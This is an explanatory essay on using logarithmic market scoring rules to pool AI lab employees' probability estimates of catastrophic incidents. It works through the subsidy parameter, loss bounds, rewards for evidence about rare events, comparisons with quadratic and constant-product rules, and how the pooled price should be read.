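# Market scoring rules for pooling AI lab staff's estimates of catastrophic incidents, and what the subsidy does to the number

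## What is a market scoring rule, and how would it pool a lab's estimates?

A market scoring rule is a way of paying a group of people to produce one probability together. The current estimate is displayed, and anyone in the group can change it. Once the outcome is known, each person gains or loses money depending on whether their change moved the estimate closer to what happened. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in the early 2000s. His logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) became the usual automated market maker (a program that is always ready to trade) for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) listed Yahoo! and Microsoft among the companies using it.

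The method suits a problem that AI developers have. Suppose a lab's managers want a single number, drawing on what all their staff know, for the probability that one of the lab's systems will cause a catastrophic incident this year, meaning deaths, damage or loss of control above a stated threshold. No single employee knows enough to answer well. The people who test models for dangerous behaviour have seen things that the security engineers have not. The security engineers know which safeguards are weaker than the documentation suggests, and the deployment staff know what customers have connected the models to.

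Developers now reach such judgements by looser methods. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that called the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research "very low". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, objected that this answer fits any risk between 0% and 50%. Five respondents at first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic messaged them to clarify, 15 of the 16 respondents were at the lowest answer, and the other had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to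 think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it warned that staff may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, and recommended that future surveys add a "<1%" option or accept any percentage.

The published verdicts are also in words rather than numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

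Letting staff write down any percentage would fix the coarseness, but it would not give them a reason to think hard or to write what they believe. Management would also still have sixteen separate percentages to combine.

### Paying one person for an honest answer

A payment rule meant to reward accuracy can give even a single respondent a reason to misreport. Ana tests models for dangerous behaviour and privately puts the chance of an incident at 1%. Suppose the lab pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports r, she receives r dollars if the incident occurs and 1 − r dollars if it does not. Her expected payment is 0.01r + 0.99(1 − r), which rises as r falls, so she does best to report zero. The same is true of everyone else who thinks the incident less likely than not, so the lab cannot tell a 1% estimate from a 40% one.

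A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without that defect: a person who cares only about expected money (economists call such a person risk-neutral) does best by reporting his true probability. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, traced the two most familiar ones to Brier, who published the quadratic rule in 1950, and Good, who published the logarithmic rule in 1952. Weather forecasters and economic forecasters have long used rules of this kind. If r_i is the probability reported for outcome i, and outcome i is what happens, the payments are:

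Quadratic: s_i = a_i + b(2r_i − Σ r_k²)

Logarithmic: s_i = a_i + b ln r_i

The constants a_i shift the payments up or down without touching the incentives, and b is the dollar amount that scales everything.

The proof that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty is short. Let p be Ana's true belief and r her report. Leaving out the constants, she expects to receive

b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

The slope of this expression with respect to r is b(p − r) / [r(1 − r)]. It is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative beyond, so the expected payment peaks exactly where she reports p. What she gives up by reporting anything else is

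b[p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between her belief and her report. It is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. If b = $10,000 and Ana believes the probability is 1%, reporting 0.5% costs her $19.44 on average, and reporting 2% costs her $31.19 on average.

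Wang and Yu (2026) show in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* that the corresponding loss under the quadratic rule is b times 2(p − r)². Both rules reward honesty, but they treat rare events very differently. If someone who believes 1% reports 0.1%, the loss at equal b is about 87 times as large under the logarithmic rule as under the quadratic rule. The quadratic loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.9 percentage points, while the logarithmic loss responds to their ratio, which is ten. A lab that wants to know whether a disaster has one chance in a thousand or one in a hundred needs a rule that is sensitive to ratios. However, the logarithmic score has no floor. A person who reports zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so any real scheme has to forbid that report.

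### Several honest answers are not yet one

If a lab paid every employee by a proper scoring rule, it would get honest estimates, but they would be hard to combine. Suppose the lab scores Ana and a colleague separately, both report 1%, and anyone without inside knowledge would have said 0.1%. If both based their estimates on the same alarming test result, the colleague's report adds nothing and the pooled estimate should be 1%. If each saw a different and independent piece of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by about ten, and someone who had seen both would put the probability at about 9%. A formula that uses only the reports cannot distinguish the two cases, because the reports are identical in both.

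Hanson called this the opinion-pooling problem and cited discouraging mathematical results about it. Ideally, a pooling formula would keep two events independent whenever every individual thinks they are independent. It would also give the same result whether people learn a new fact before or after the pooling, and whether someone drops a variable from the problem before or after the pooling. But a formula that meets any two of these three conditions must simply copy one person's distribution. Hanson observed that people building large probability models therefore usually choose a single expert for each quantity. In a lab, that would mean asking the head of safety and discarding what everyone else knows.

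### Why not let staff bet with each other?

Betting markets avoid the pooling problem because participants can react to one another. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of one cent corresponds to a probability of 1%. A trader who knows something that isn't reflected in the price can buy or sell until it is. Nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are, since people who misjudge their own expertise lose money.

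Most prediction markets use an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell in which every trade needs a willing buyer and a willing seller. This would cause two problems inside a lab.

Trading tends to stall in markets with few traders. If Ana alone knows something about the incident, and her colleagues all know that they don't, no one has a reason to post an offer for her to accept. Hanson used this case to show that an ordinary market can fail to acquire the information of a single well-informed person. Leaving an offer open for a long time is also risky, because news may arrive and someone may accept the offer at the old price. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, found the same division between markets with few and many traders in current practice. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, run order books, and Polymarket abandoned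 an automated market maker to do so. She argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost only until enough traders arrive. Counterparties would be scarce in a lab with a few dozen informed people and a question on which nothing may change for months.

The other difficulty would remain even with plenty of traders. Traders can only pass money among themselves, so one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Suppose that Ana offers to buy the contract at half a cent. A careful colleague concludes that she has probably seen something bad and declines to sell. Ana should likewise distrust anyone eager to sell to her. This is the no-trade argument, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved as a theorem in 1982. It holds that rational people who have no risks to hedge should not bet against each other, even when they hold valuable private information. Such a market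 therefore needs somebody to behave foolishly, which Hanson called the problem of "irrational participation". In public markets, the informed can profit from people who trade for fun or out of overconfidence. A market of safety researchers asked about a disaster at their own company would probably have fewer such people.

### Hanson's rule

Hanson's solution was to keep the scoring rule and let people take turns with it. The sponsor, here the AI developer or a body acting for it, funds the scheme and posts an opening probability. Anyone may then replace the displayed probability with a new one. Whoever does so will receive the score of the new report and pay the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule the constants drop out, and a trader who moves the probability of the incident from "old" to "new" ends up with

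b ln(new/old) if the incident happens, and

b ln[(1 − new)/(1 − old)] if it does not.

If the result is negative, the trader pays. The proof that honest reporting is best still holds, because the old report is already posted and the trader can't change what he owes for it. He maximises his expected total by maximising the expected score of his own report, which he does by reporting what he believes. Chen and Pennock point out that this holds for a risk-neutral trader who takes part only once; someone who plans to return may gain by misleading the others first.

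The intermediate terms in the payments also cancel. If the displayed probability goes from r₀ to r₁ to r₂ and the incident happens, the traders together receive b ln(r₁/r₀) + b ln(r₂/r₁), which equals b ln(r₂/r₀). The same is true of any number of steps. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, concluded that the sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last reports, however many people trade in between and however often. A lab that pooled sixteen employees' estimates this way would owe the equivalent of one score, instead of the sixteen it would owe if it scored them separately.

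In a small example, the sponsor sets b at $10,000 and opens the question at 0.1%. Ana believes the probability is 1% and moves the display there. Ben, who works on the security of deployed models, knows of a safeguard that makes the incident less likely than Ana thinks, so he moves the display down to 0.5%. Trading then stops. The formulas give the following ledger, with the larger sums rounded to the nearest dollar.

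| | Change to the display | If the incident happens | If it does not | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% to 1% | +$23,026 | −$90.50 | $90.50 |
| Ben | 1% to 0.5% | −$6,931 | +$50.38 | $6,931 |
| Sponsor | opened at 0.1%, closed at 0.5% | −$16,094 | +$40.12 | |

If the incident happens, Ana receives $23,026 and Ben owes $6,931 for having moved the number the wrong way. The sponsor pays the remaining $16,094, which is b ln 5 because the number rose fivefold from opening to close. If the incident doesn't happen, Ana owes $90.50, which covers Ben's winnings and leaves the sponsor $40.12. However people trade, the sponsor can never lose more than b ln 1,000, or about $69,078.

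The no-trade argument does not apply here, because the traders are no longer betting only against each other. As a group, they can expect to make money from the sponsor whenever they improve on its opening estimate, so it is rational for them to trade. The scheme also works when few people trade. It would act as an ordinary scoring rule for one person if Ana were the only employee using it, and it acts like a market when many people do.

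The market also gives traders a way to handle the two reports of 1% that no formula could combine. Ana's colleague sees the displayed estimate of 1% before he trades, and has to judge whether it already includes his evidence. If he knows the same test result that Ana knew, he leaves the estimate alone. If his evidence is new, he raises it to about 9%. This leaves the task of telling the two cases apart to someone who knows his own evidence, rather than to a formula.

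He still has to infer Ana's, however, because the price shows how far she moved the number but not why. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this step with language models as the traders. In each of his markets, which ran on the LMSR, three models received private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. Theory predicted that rational traders would find the answer in every set-up. The median market gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 in the two easier set-ups, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where each trader had to reason about what the others had inferred from one another. Newer models did better on everything except the hardest. These traders had no employer to worry about, but Galanis notes that experiments with human subjects have found a similar ceiling. The payment rule therefore gives Ben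 a reason to report his best estimate, but that estimate may still rest on a misreading of Ana's trade.

### The same market as a seller of shares

Few people would enjoy typing probabilities into a box and signing up for the difference of two logarithms. In practice an LMSR usually looks like a shop. It sells "Yes" shares that pay $1 if the incident happens and "No" shares that pay $1 if it does not, and it adjusts its prices after every sale. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out the standard form. Let q_i be the number of shares outstanding on outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

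C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)),

and charges a trader the amount by which his purchase raises it: C after the trade minus C before it. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of C, which works out as

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_k/b).

These prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. With two outcomes, the log-odds of the incident, ln[p/(1 − p)], equal the number of Yes shares minus the number of No shares, divided by b. If b is $10,000, it takes 10,000 shares to move the log-odds by one unit.

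Moving the price from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3116, so Ana buys 23,116 Yes shares. The first share costs her a tenth of a cent and the last a full cent, for a total of $90.50. If the incident happens, her shares pay $23,116, a profit of $23,026, as in the ledger. Ben buys 6,982 No shares for $6,931, about 99.3 cents each. If the incident doesn't happen, his shares pay $6,982, a profit of $50.38.

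The match is exact and extends beyond the logarithmic rule. Chen and Pennock describe a one-to-one correspondence between strictly proper market scoring rules and market makers with convex cost functions, where traders make the same profits under either as long as all prices are positive. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that taking the convex conjugate of the cost function yields the function from which the scoring rule follows. For the LMSR, that function is b Σ p_i ln p_i, the expected logarithmic score of a person who reports honestly.

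To open the market at 0.1% rather than at even odds, the sponsor enters notional starting shares, which nobody owns. The log-odds of 0.1% are −6.9068, so the sponsor can enter 69,068 No shares and zero Yes shares. The cost function then starts at $69,078, which is also the most that the sponsor can lose. The sponsor could produce the same prices by entering zero No shares and minus 69,068 Yes shares. The cost function would then start at only $10, but the sponsor could still lose $69,078, nearly seven thousand times as much. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) warns that the opening value of the cost function no longer caps the loss when a starting quantity is negative.

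A lab would probably want to ask several linked questions, such as whether it will release a certain model by June and whether an incident will follow if it does. In his 2007 paper, Hanson argues for the logarithmic version mainly because of how it handles such links. Someone who knows about the model's dangers but has no view on the release schedule can bet on an incident given release. Under the LMSR, this bet doesn't change the displayed probability of release, and he neither gains nor loses if the release never happens. Hanson proved that no other market scoring rule has this property once there are three or more possible outcomes. Accepting bets on every combination of events also costs the sponsor no more than running a separate market on each event, at the same b. Computation does limit how many questions the market can combine. Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 combinations of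 answers, but thirty have more than a billion, and Chen and colleagues showed that exact pricing can become intractable even when traders may place only very simple bets. A handful of questions about one lab's models would not cause this problem.

### Deposits

A trader who loses has to pay, but he may be unwilling or unable to when the time comes. Hanson's rule therefore requires each trader to show in advance that he can cover the most his change could cost him, for instance by depositing that amount. In the share form, the deposit is just the purchase price. Ana deposits $90.50 for a chance to win $23,026, and Ben deposits $6,931 for a chance to win $50.38.

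If Ben is right, he earns about 0.7% on money he cannot touch until the question closes. A savings account paying 1% a year would earn him $69 over twelve months with no risk of losing it all. By his own estimate of 0.5%, he would make $15.47 on average, so the trade is still favourable, but only if he counts the use of his $6,931 as worth nothing.

The imbalance comes from the rarity of the event. Halving the displayed probability of the incident puts b ln 2 at risk, which is $6,931 here, whatever the starting probability. The reward shrinks as the starting probability falls. It is $50.38 for a correction from 1% to 0.5%, and $5.00 for one from the opening 0.1% to 0.05%. Raising a small probability risks little for a large reward.

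A trader who already holds shares can need less new money. If Ana had changed her mind and lowered the displayed probability to 0.5%, she would have sold back some of her Yes shares. She would have needed no new money, and her possible loss would have fallen from $90.50 to $40.12. Hanson argued for accepting earlier bets as collateral in this way, because requiring fresh cash for every trade would discourage small corrections. This does not help an employee like Ben, who has no shares and believes his colleagues have overreacted. Unless someone else covers his deposit, the displayed probability may stay too high because nobody finds it worth the money to lower it.

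## How does the loss bound set the subsidy, and what does it buy when the event is rare?

The payments between successive traders cancel, so the sponsor's bill depends only on where the displayed probability starts and where it ends. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, write the bill in one line. If outcome i occurs, the sponsor loses

b ln(final probability of i / opening probability of i).

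The final probability cannot exceed 1, so this loss cannot exceed b ln(1/opening probability of i). The sponsor can lose most when the outcome it thought least likely occurs, so the loss bound is b ln(1/smallest opening probability). If the market opens with n equally likely outcomes, the bound is b ln n. With b = $10,000, the bound is $6,931 for a yes-or-no question opened at even odds. For the incident question, opened at 0.1%, it is $69,078, the same as for a market opened with a thousand equally likely outcomes. The loss can approach the bound but never reach it, because no finite number of shares moves the price to 100%.

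The share form gives the same answer and shows how the loss builds up. A Yes share sold at price p costs the sponsor 1 − p if the incident happens. Raising the price by a small amount dp takes b dp/[p(1 − p)] shares, so that step costs the sponsor b dp/p. Adding up the steps from the opening probability p₀ to 1 gives b ln(1/p₀). The cost of a price rise therefore depends only on the ratio between the new price and the old one. The rises from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and from 10% to 100% each cost $23,026, one third of the $69,078.

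The loss bound grows only logarithmically, so adding outcomes costs the sponsor little. If the lab divided incidents by severity and opened the worst category at 0.01%, the bound would rise by b ln 10, to $92,103. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) finds that one LMSR needs less collateral than a set of separate order books on the same n outcomes, by a factor that grows like n/ln n. Running separate markets on overlapping questions is also expensive, because the sponsor pays for the same information several times. Moshrefi and colleagues replayed real bets on combinations of events in 83 basketball games. Independent LMSR markets lost $174,050 in total, while a design that carried information over from the simple bets to the combinations made $31 with the same b.

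### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The loss bound is the amount a finance department would have to set aside. It is a poor guide to what the market will probably cost, and a worse one to what any trader can expect to earn. For the incident question, the three amounts are:

| | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | b ln(1/p₀) | $69,078 |
| Worst-case expected loss, for a sponsor who believes 0.1% | b × entropy of p₀ | $79 |
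| Expected payment for raising 0.1% to a correct 1% | b × information gain | $141 |

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, equal here to −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. Hanson derived the second amount by assuming that traders become certain of the outcome before the market closes. The sponsor then pays the full $69,078 if the incident happens and b ln(1/0.999), or $10.01, if it does not. A sponsor who believes its opening probability weights these payments by 0.1% and 99.9%, and expects to pay $79.07. Hanson noted that a sponsor minimises its expected loss by opening the market at the probability it believes.

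The $79 figure is right only if the probability it assumes is right. If the true probability is 1%, and traders again become certain before the market closes, the expected cost is $701.

The third amount is b times the KL divergence between the new probability and the old one. It is Ana's expected profit by her own estimate. Moshrefi and colleagues show that it is also the sponsor's expected loss if the closing probability is right. When Ben lowered Ana's 1% to 0.5% and trading stopped, the sponsor's expected loss at the closing probability was $40.55, of which $15.47 was Ben's expected profit.

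One payment of $141 can exceed a worst-case expected loss of $79 because the payment is averaged using a probability of 1% and the loss using 0.1%. Someone who believes 0.1% must also believe that alarming findings are rare, because the average of the beliefs they might hold later has to equal the belief they hold now. Suppose that Ana has not yet run her test. It has a one in twenty chance of an alarming result, which would raise the probability of an incident to 1%. Otherwise the probability falls to about 0.053%. She would expect to earn $141 after an alarming result and $1.36 otherwise, for an average of $8.33. In his 2007 paper, Hanson describes this kind of average as a difference of entropies, so the sponsor pays, in expectation, for the uncertainty that trading removes.

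So before Ana does any work, the market offers her $8.33 to do it. That might persuade her to report a result she already had, but it would not persuade her to spend an afternoon getting one.

### Rare wins, small averages

Ana's $141 is her expected profit from a 1% chance of winning $23,026 and a 99% chance of losing $90.50. If she found a hundred independent questions like this one, and her 1% estimate was right for each, she would expect to make about $14,000 in total. But there is a 37% chance that none of the hundred incidents would happen, in which case she would lose $9,050.

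As sponsor, the lab must be prepared to lose up to $491 for each dollar that Ana expects to earn. Raising b does not change this ratio, because it multiplies both amounts equally. Offering her an expected $1,000 would require a loss bound of about $491,000.

Evidence of the same strength earns a far larger expected reward on a balanced question. Ana's finding multiplies the odds by about ten. On a question opened at 50%, such a finding would raise the probability to 91% and earn an expected $3,906, against a loss bound of $6,931. The lab would set aside $1.77 for each dollar of expected reward. For still rarer events, the ratio worsens because the expected reward falls and the bound rises. If the question opened at 0.01% and Ana correctly raised it to 0.1%, she would expect to earn $14, and the bound would be $92,103.

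Traders earn the least for evidence that an incident is unlikely. If the incident does not happen, all traders together can collect at most $10.01 from the sponsor by lowering the probability from 0.1%. Someone who spent months proving a safeguard sound could earn more than that only by correcting a colleague who had raised the probability.

### Would it be cheaper to open at 50%?

Opening the market at even odds would reduce the reserve the lab needs from $69,078 to $6,931, but the sponsor could pay nearly all of it for information the lab already has. Everyone at the lab knows that a catastrophic incident this year is less likely than not. The first employee to log in could move the probability to 0.1%, and he would receive $6,921 if no incident occurred. Ana could then raise the probability to 1% for the same expected profit of $141 as before. If 1% is correct and the market closes there,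 the sponsor's expected cost is $6,371, compared with $141 to reach the same final number from an opening of 0.1%.

The bound is lower only because the first trader takes over most of the risk. To move the probability from 50% to 0.1%, he must deposit b ln 500, or $62,146, which pays Ana if the incident happens. Together with the sponsor's $6,931, it again comes to $69,078. Few employees would tie up that much money, so the market's probability would reflect their savings more than their beliefs. With a deposit of $1,000, the first trader could lower the probability only to 45%, and twenty colleagues depositing $1,000 each could get it no lower than 6.8%.

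### The quadratic rule pays less for tail information

These rewards also depend on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, with the same b of $10,000, Ana would win $358 if the incident happened and lose $1.98 if it did not. Her expected reward would be $1.62.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain the difference by treating a forecast as an aid to decisions. If a manager will order a safety review when the probability of an incident is above some threshold c, a better forecast helps her only if c lies between the old probability and the new one. Nearly every proper scoring rule can be written as a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions, one for each possible threshold. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives threshold c a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. In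 the forms used here, the two rules give a 50% threshold the same weight. At a threshold of 1%, the logarithmic weight is about 25 times the quadratic one, and at 0.1%, about 250 times.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the same weights and finds no obvious general reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another. A lab asking about catastrophes does have a reason, because the decisions it cares about, such as whether to delay a release, depend on thresholds well below 10%, and under the quadratic rule most of the subsidy goes to thresholds above that.

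Comparing the two rules at equal b is not quite fair, though, because b means different things in each. Hanson's 2007 paper even writes the quadratic rule at half the scale of his 2003 paper, which would cut Ana's reward to 81 cents. The maximum losses also differ. From an opening of 0.1%, with b = $10,000, the quadratic rule can lose at most $19,960 and the logarithmic rule $69,078. If the lab raised the quadratic b to $34,608 to make the maximum losses equal, Ana would expect to earn $5.61 under the quadratic rule and 25 times as much under the logarithmic rule.

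### No rule is more liquid everywhere

Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, proved that among market makers with the same loss bound, none can be at least as liquid as a different one at every price. They define liquidity as the number of shares it takes to move the price by a given amount. So although the logarithmic rule does better than the quadratic one near zero, no other rule with the same loss bound can do better than the logarithmic rule at every price. In the LMSR, liquidity is b/[p(1 − p)] shares per dollar of price. With b = $10,000, it takes about 400 shares to move the price by one percentage point near 50%, and about 10,100 near 1%.

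A graph of the price of a Yes share against the number sold shows why. If the event happens, the sponsor loses a dollar minus the price on each share, so its largest loss is the area between the curve and the one-dollar line. Greater liquidity means a flatter curve, and a curve that is flatter everywhere needs more sales to approach a dollar, which leaves a larger area above it. Chen and Pennock assume smooth prices, a rule that treats all outcomes alike, and a market that opens at even odds, but on a yes-or-no question the argument about areas also holds for an opening price of 0.1%.

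They also found that the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum of liquidity is to let the price rise in a straight line, as the quadratic rule does. If both markets start at 50%, where the LMSR's liquidity is lowest, the quadratic rule would risk $5,000 to match that liquidity, while the LMSR risks $6,931. The additional $1,931 pays for more liquidity nearer the extremes.

Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, extended the trade-off to a much wider class of markets. They were concerned with the information lost when traders must buy whole shares, because someone whose belief falls between the cost of buying one share and the proceeds from selling one has no reason to trade. In the lab's market that gap is about a ten-thousandth of a cent at a price of 1%, so a lab can ignore it. They also point out that the market maker pays more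 when its final prices are a good estimate of what happens, so a sponsor that loses money has usually got a good estimate in return.

The LMSR's only control, b, sets both the sponsor's worst-case loss and how readily prices respond to trades. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, counts this among the rule's practical drawbacks. If b is too small, tiny trades cause large price swings; if it is too large, prices barely move and the sponsor commits to a large subsidy. (A larger b also gives the opening probability more weight in the pooled number.) Platforms such as Manifold Markets use variants of another rule, the constant-product market maker, which holds a pool of Yes and No shares and sets prices so that every trade leaves the product of the two quantities unchanged.

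For two outcomes, the constant-product rule is the same as a market maker that Chen and Pennock derived from logarithmic utility. They found that, at an equal loss bound, it is less liquid than the LMSR near 50% and more liquid near the extremes, so a lab might prefer it for rare events. The next table shows what each of the three rules would pay with a loss bound of $69,078 and an opening probability of 0.1%.

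| Rule | Worst-case expected loss, for a sponsor who believes 0.1% | Expected reward for raising 0.1% to a correct 1% | Expected reward for raising 1% to a correct 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $69 | $5.61 | $16,619 |
| Logarithmic | $79 | $141 | $16,145 |
| Constant product | $138 | $324 | $8,797 |

The constant-product rule more than doubles Ana's reward, partly because the lab spends more on average. If the lab scaled the rule down to an expected loss of $79, her reward would be $186. The rest of the increase comes from paying less for the later stages of a crisis, when the probability is already climbing past 1%. A lab that wants early warnings might well accept that exchange. But it would give up the property for which Hanson chose the logarithm, that a bet on an incident given release doesn't change the probability of release.

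### Where the subsidy is spent

Fixing the loss bound doesn't determine which price movements the money should reward. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to decide. In its model, the sponsor loses money whenever news changes the fair price and informed traders buy or sell at the old one. The rate of loss is half the market's liquidity multiplied by the variance of the fair price. Liquidity therefore costs the sponsor more at prices where beliefs move a lot than at prices where they hardly move.

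They compare this rate with the pool value, which in their model equals what the sponsor can still expect to lose before the question closes. For the LMSR, the pool value is b times the entropy of the current price, so at the opening it is again Hanson's $79. They call a market maker uniform if, for a given flow of information, it loses the same fraction of its pool value at every price. No other design has a smaller worst-case fraction across prices.

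Whether a rule is uniform depends on how beliefs move. If each new piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by a similar amount, as a series of independent test results would, the constant-product rule is uniform. Under that pattern, the fraction of its pool that the LMSR pays out for a given flow of evidence is about a third as large at a price of 0.1% as at 50%. The LMSR is uniform if the variance of the price is proportional to p(1 − p) times the entropy. If the variance is proportional to p(1 − p) alone, the uniform rule has the same pool value as the quadratic rule, up to scale. Choosing among the three rules therefore means guessing how news of the incident would arrive.

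Moallemi and colleagues make strong assumptions about that news. They assume that the fair price moves without jumps or predictable drift and ends at 0 or 1 at a fixed time. Its volatility is assumed to be the product of two factors, one depending only on the price and the other only on the date. They also assume that traders immediately bring the market into line with the fair price. An election or a football match may come close to this, because polls and scores change bit by bit, many people watch them, and the result is due on a known day.

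A catastrophic AI incident could take the price from 0.1% to nearly 100% in an hour. In the LMSR, whoever heard first could then collect almost the whole $69,078, unless the lab had already closed the market. The lab would be paying for speed in passing on bad news, although it wanted foresight. In a year without an incident, the fair price would fall a little each month because less time remained. A continuous price with no drift can neither jump nor decline in this way. Traders at a lab also have no outside price to copy, so if Ana is on holiday when the evidence changes, the market may stay wrong until she returns.

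Asking where the money goes is still useful without these assumptions. Moallemi and colleagues regard equal treatment of all prices as one choice among several. They mention a designer who values information more at the probabilities where a decision is most sensitive, such as 50% for a decision that changes at that point. A lab that would halt a release if the risk of an incident reached 1% could instead concentrate liquidity around 1%. It would then pay less for news that moved the probability from 20% to 40%, but by that point it should already have halted the release.

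## What does the pooled number mean, and how does the subsidy parameter change it?

Suppose the lab opens its incident question at 0.1% with b = $10,000. Ten informed employees trade until none wants to trade further, and the price settles at 0.22%. All ten may believe the risk is 1%, though a manager could easily take the price to mean that her staff put it at about one in 460. If each employee reached 1% from an independent piece of evidence, someone who had seen all ten pieces would be almost certain that an incident was coming.

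The meaning of the pooled number depends on whether traders change their minds when they see one another's trades, and on whether they dislike risk. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the first distinction to divide earlier theory into models where people start from the same beliefs but receive different information, and models where they start from different beliefs but see the same information. Adding traders' attitude to risk gives three readings of the number.

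| What traders do | What the number approaches | What b changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from prices, and ignore risk | The probability given all their evidence together | The cost, and the effort people make |
| Keep their own opinions, and ignore risk | The opinion of whoever traded last | The cost |
| Keep their own opinions, and dislike risk | A weighted average of their opinions and the opening probability | The number itself |

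### If traders learn from one another

The most favourable reading requires a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Ben can then infer something about Ana's evidence from her trade, she can infer something about his from his next trade, and the price can move towards what they would believe after sharing everything. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that the price reaches that belief for a broad class of contracts, even when a few large traders plan ahead. His traders are risk-neutral, so multiplying every payment by ten doesn't change their best choices. In this model, b affects what the sponsor pays but not where the price ends up.

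The class of contracts matters because a price can fail to reveal what traders know. Suppose Ana knows which of two model versions the lab shipped, and Ben knows which version the safeguard was built for. The risk is 1% if the versions differ and 0.1% if they match. If all four combinations are equally likely, Ana and Ben each estimate the risk at 0.55%, whatever they have seen. Neither has a reason to move the price from 0.55%, so neither learns anything from the other, although one conversation would tell them whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. This problem arises only when the probabilities are exactly balanced. If the lab was even slightly more likely to have shipped one version, Ben's trade would reveal which safeguard he had seen.

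Ostrovsky calls a contract separable if no such trap exists for any prior under which its value is still uncertain. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) found that very few contracts stay separable regardless of who trades and what each person knows. They then let traders pay for additional evidence before each trade. In one of their examples, two traders are stuck at a price of 4/7 for a worthless contract. When one obtains a noisy signal, he lowers the price to 5/14. The other can then work out that the contract is worthless, and he lowers the price to zero, making a profit without having paid for any evidence.

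This means b matters even when traders ignore risk. A tenfold increase in b makes a given piece of evidence ten times as rewarding relative to its cost. Galanis and Mikhalishchev found that, for nearly all contracts, lowering the cost of evidence enough removes every trap, and that this happens suddenly at a threshold. But they also found contracts where traps can remain at any cost above zero. These include any contract that has one value in two situations and a higher value in two others, as the contract on mismatched versions does. A lab therefore can't count on a larger subsidy to bring out evidence that makes sense only in combination.

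Traders also need to know how much evidence the current price already contains. In *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) worked out a simple case in which each trader has seen a private sample of the same size and knows how many people traded earlier. Each trader gives the current price the weight of all the earlier samples and adds their own. The final price is the average of the opening price and everyone's sample averages. If ten employees had each seen a rate of 1%, the price would end at 0.92% for any b, with the opening probability counting as an eleventh sample. Traders who didn't know how many people had traded before them could not choose the right weight, so Abernethy and colleagues recommend that the market display the number of trades.

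### If traders keep their own opinions and ignore risk

Suppose Ana believes 1% and Ben believes 0.5%, and neither takes the other's view as a reason to reconsider. A risk-neutral trader moves the price all the way to his own belief. The number is therefore 1% after Ana trades and 0.5% after Ben does, and a manager who checks it sees only the belief of whoever traded last. Yu and colleagues note that such a price may never settle, and Abernethy and colleagues conclude that the market then doesn't aggregate beliefs in any meaningful sense.

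The subsidy parameter b doesn't change this number, but it does change how fast the bets grow. With b = $10,000, each full round adds 6,982 Yes shares to Ana's holdings and 6,982 No shares to Ben's, and Ben has to put up another $6,931. After ten rounds he would have committed nearly $70,000. In practice, one of them runs out of money or becomes unwilling to risk more. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier result that the price in a yes-or-no LMSR converges to the median belief when risk-neutral traders have limited budgets.

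### If traders keep their own opinions and dislike risk

Most people would stop long before they had staked $70,000, because they dislike risk. The usual model assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the richer they are. Under exponential utility, that value falls at a constant percentage rate, set by a dollar amount called the risk tolerance, t. Each additional t dollars of wealth cuts the value of the next dollar to about 37% of what it was. Someone with a risk tolerance of $500 would barely be willing to accept a coin toss that won them $500 or lost them $245.

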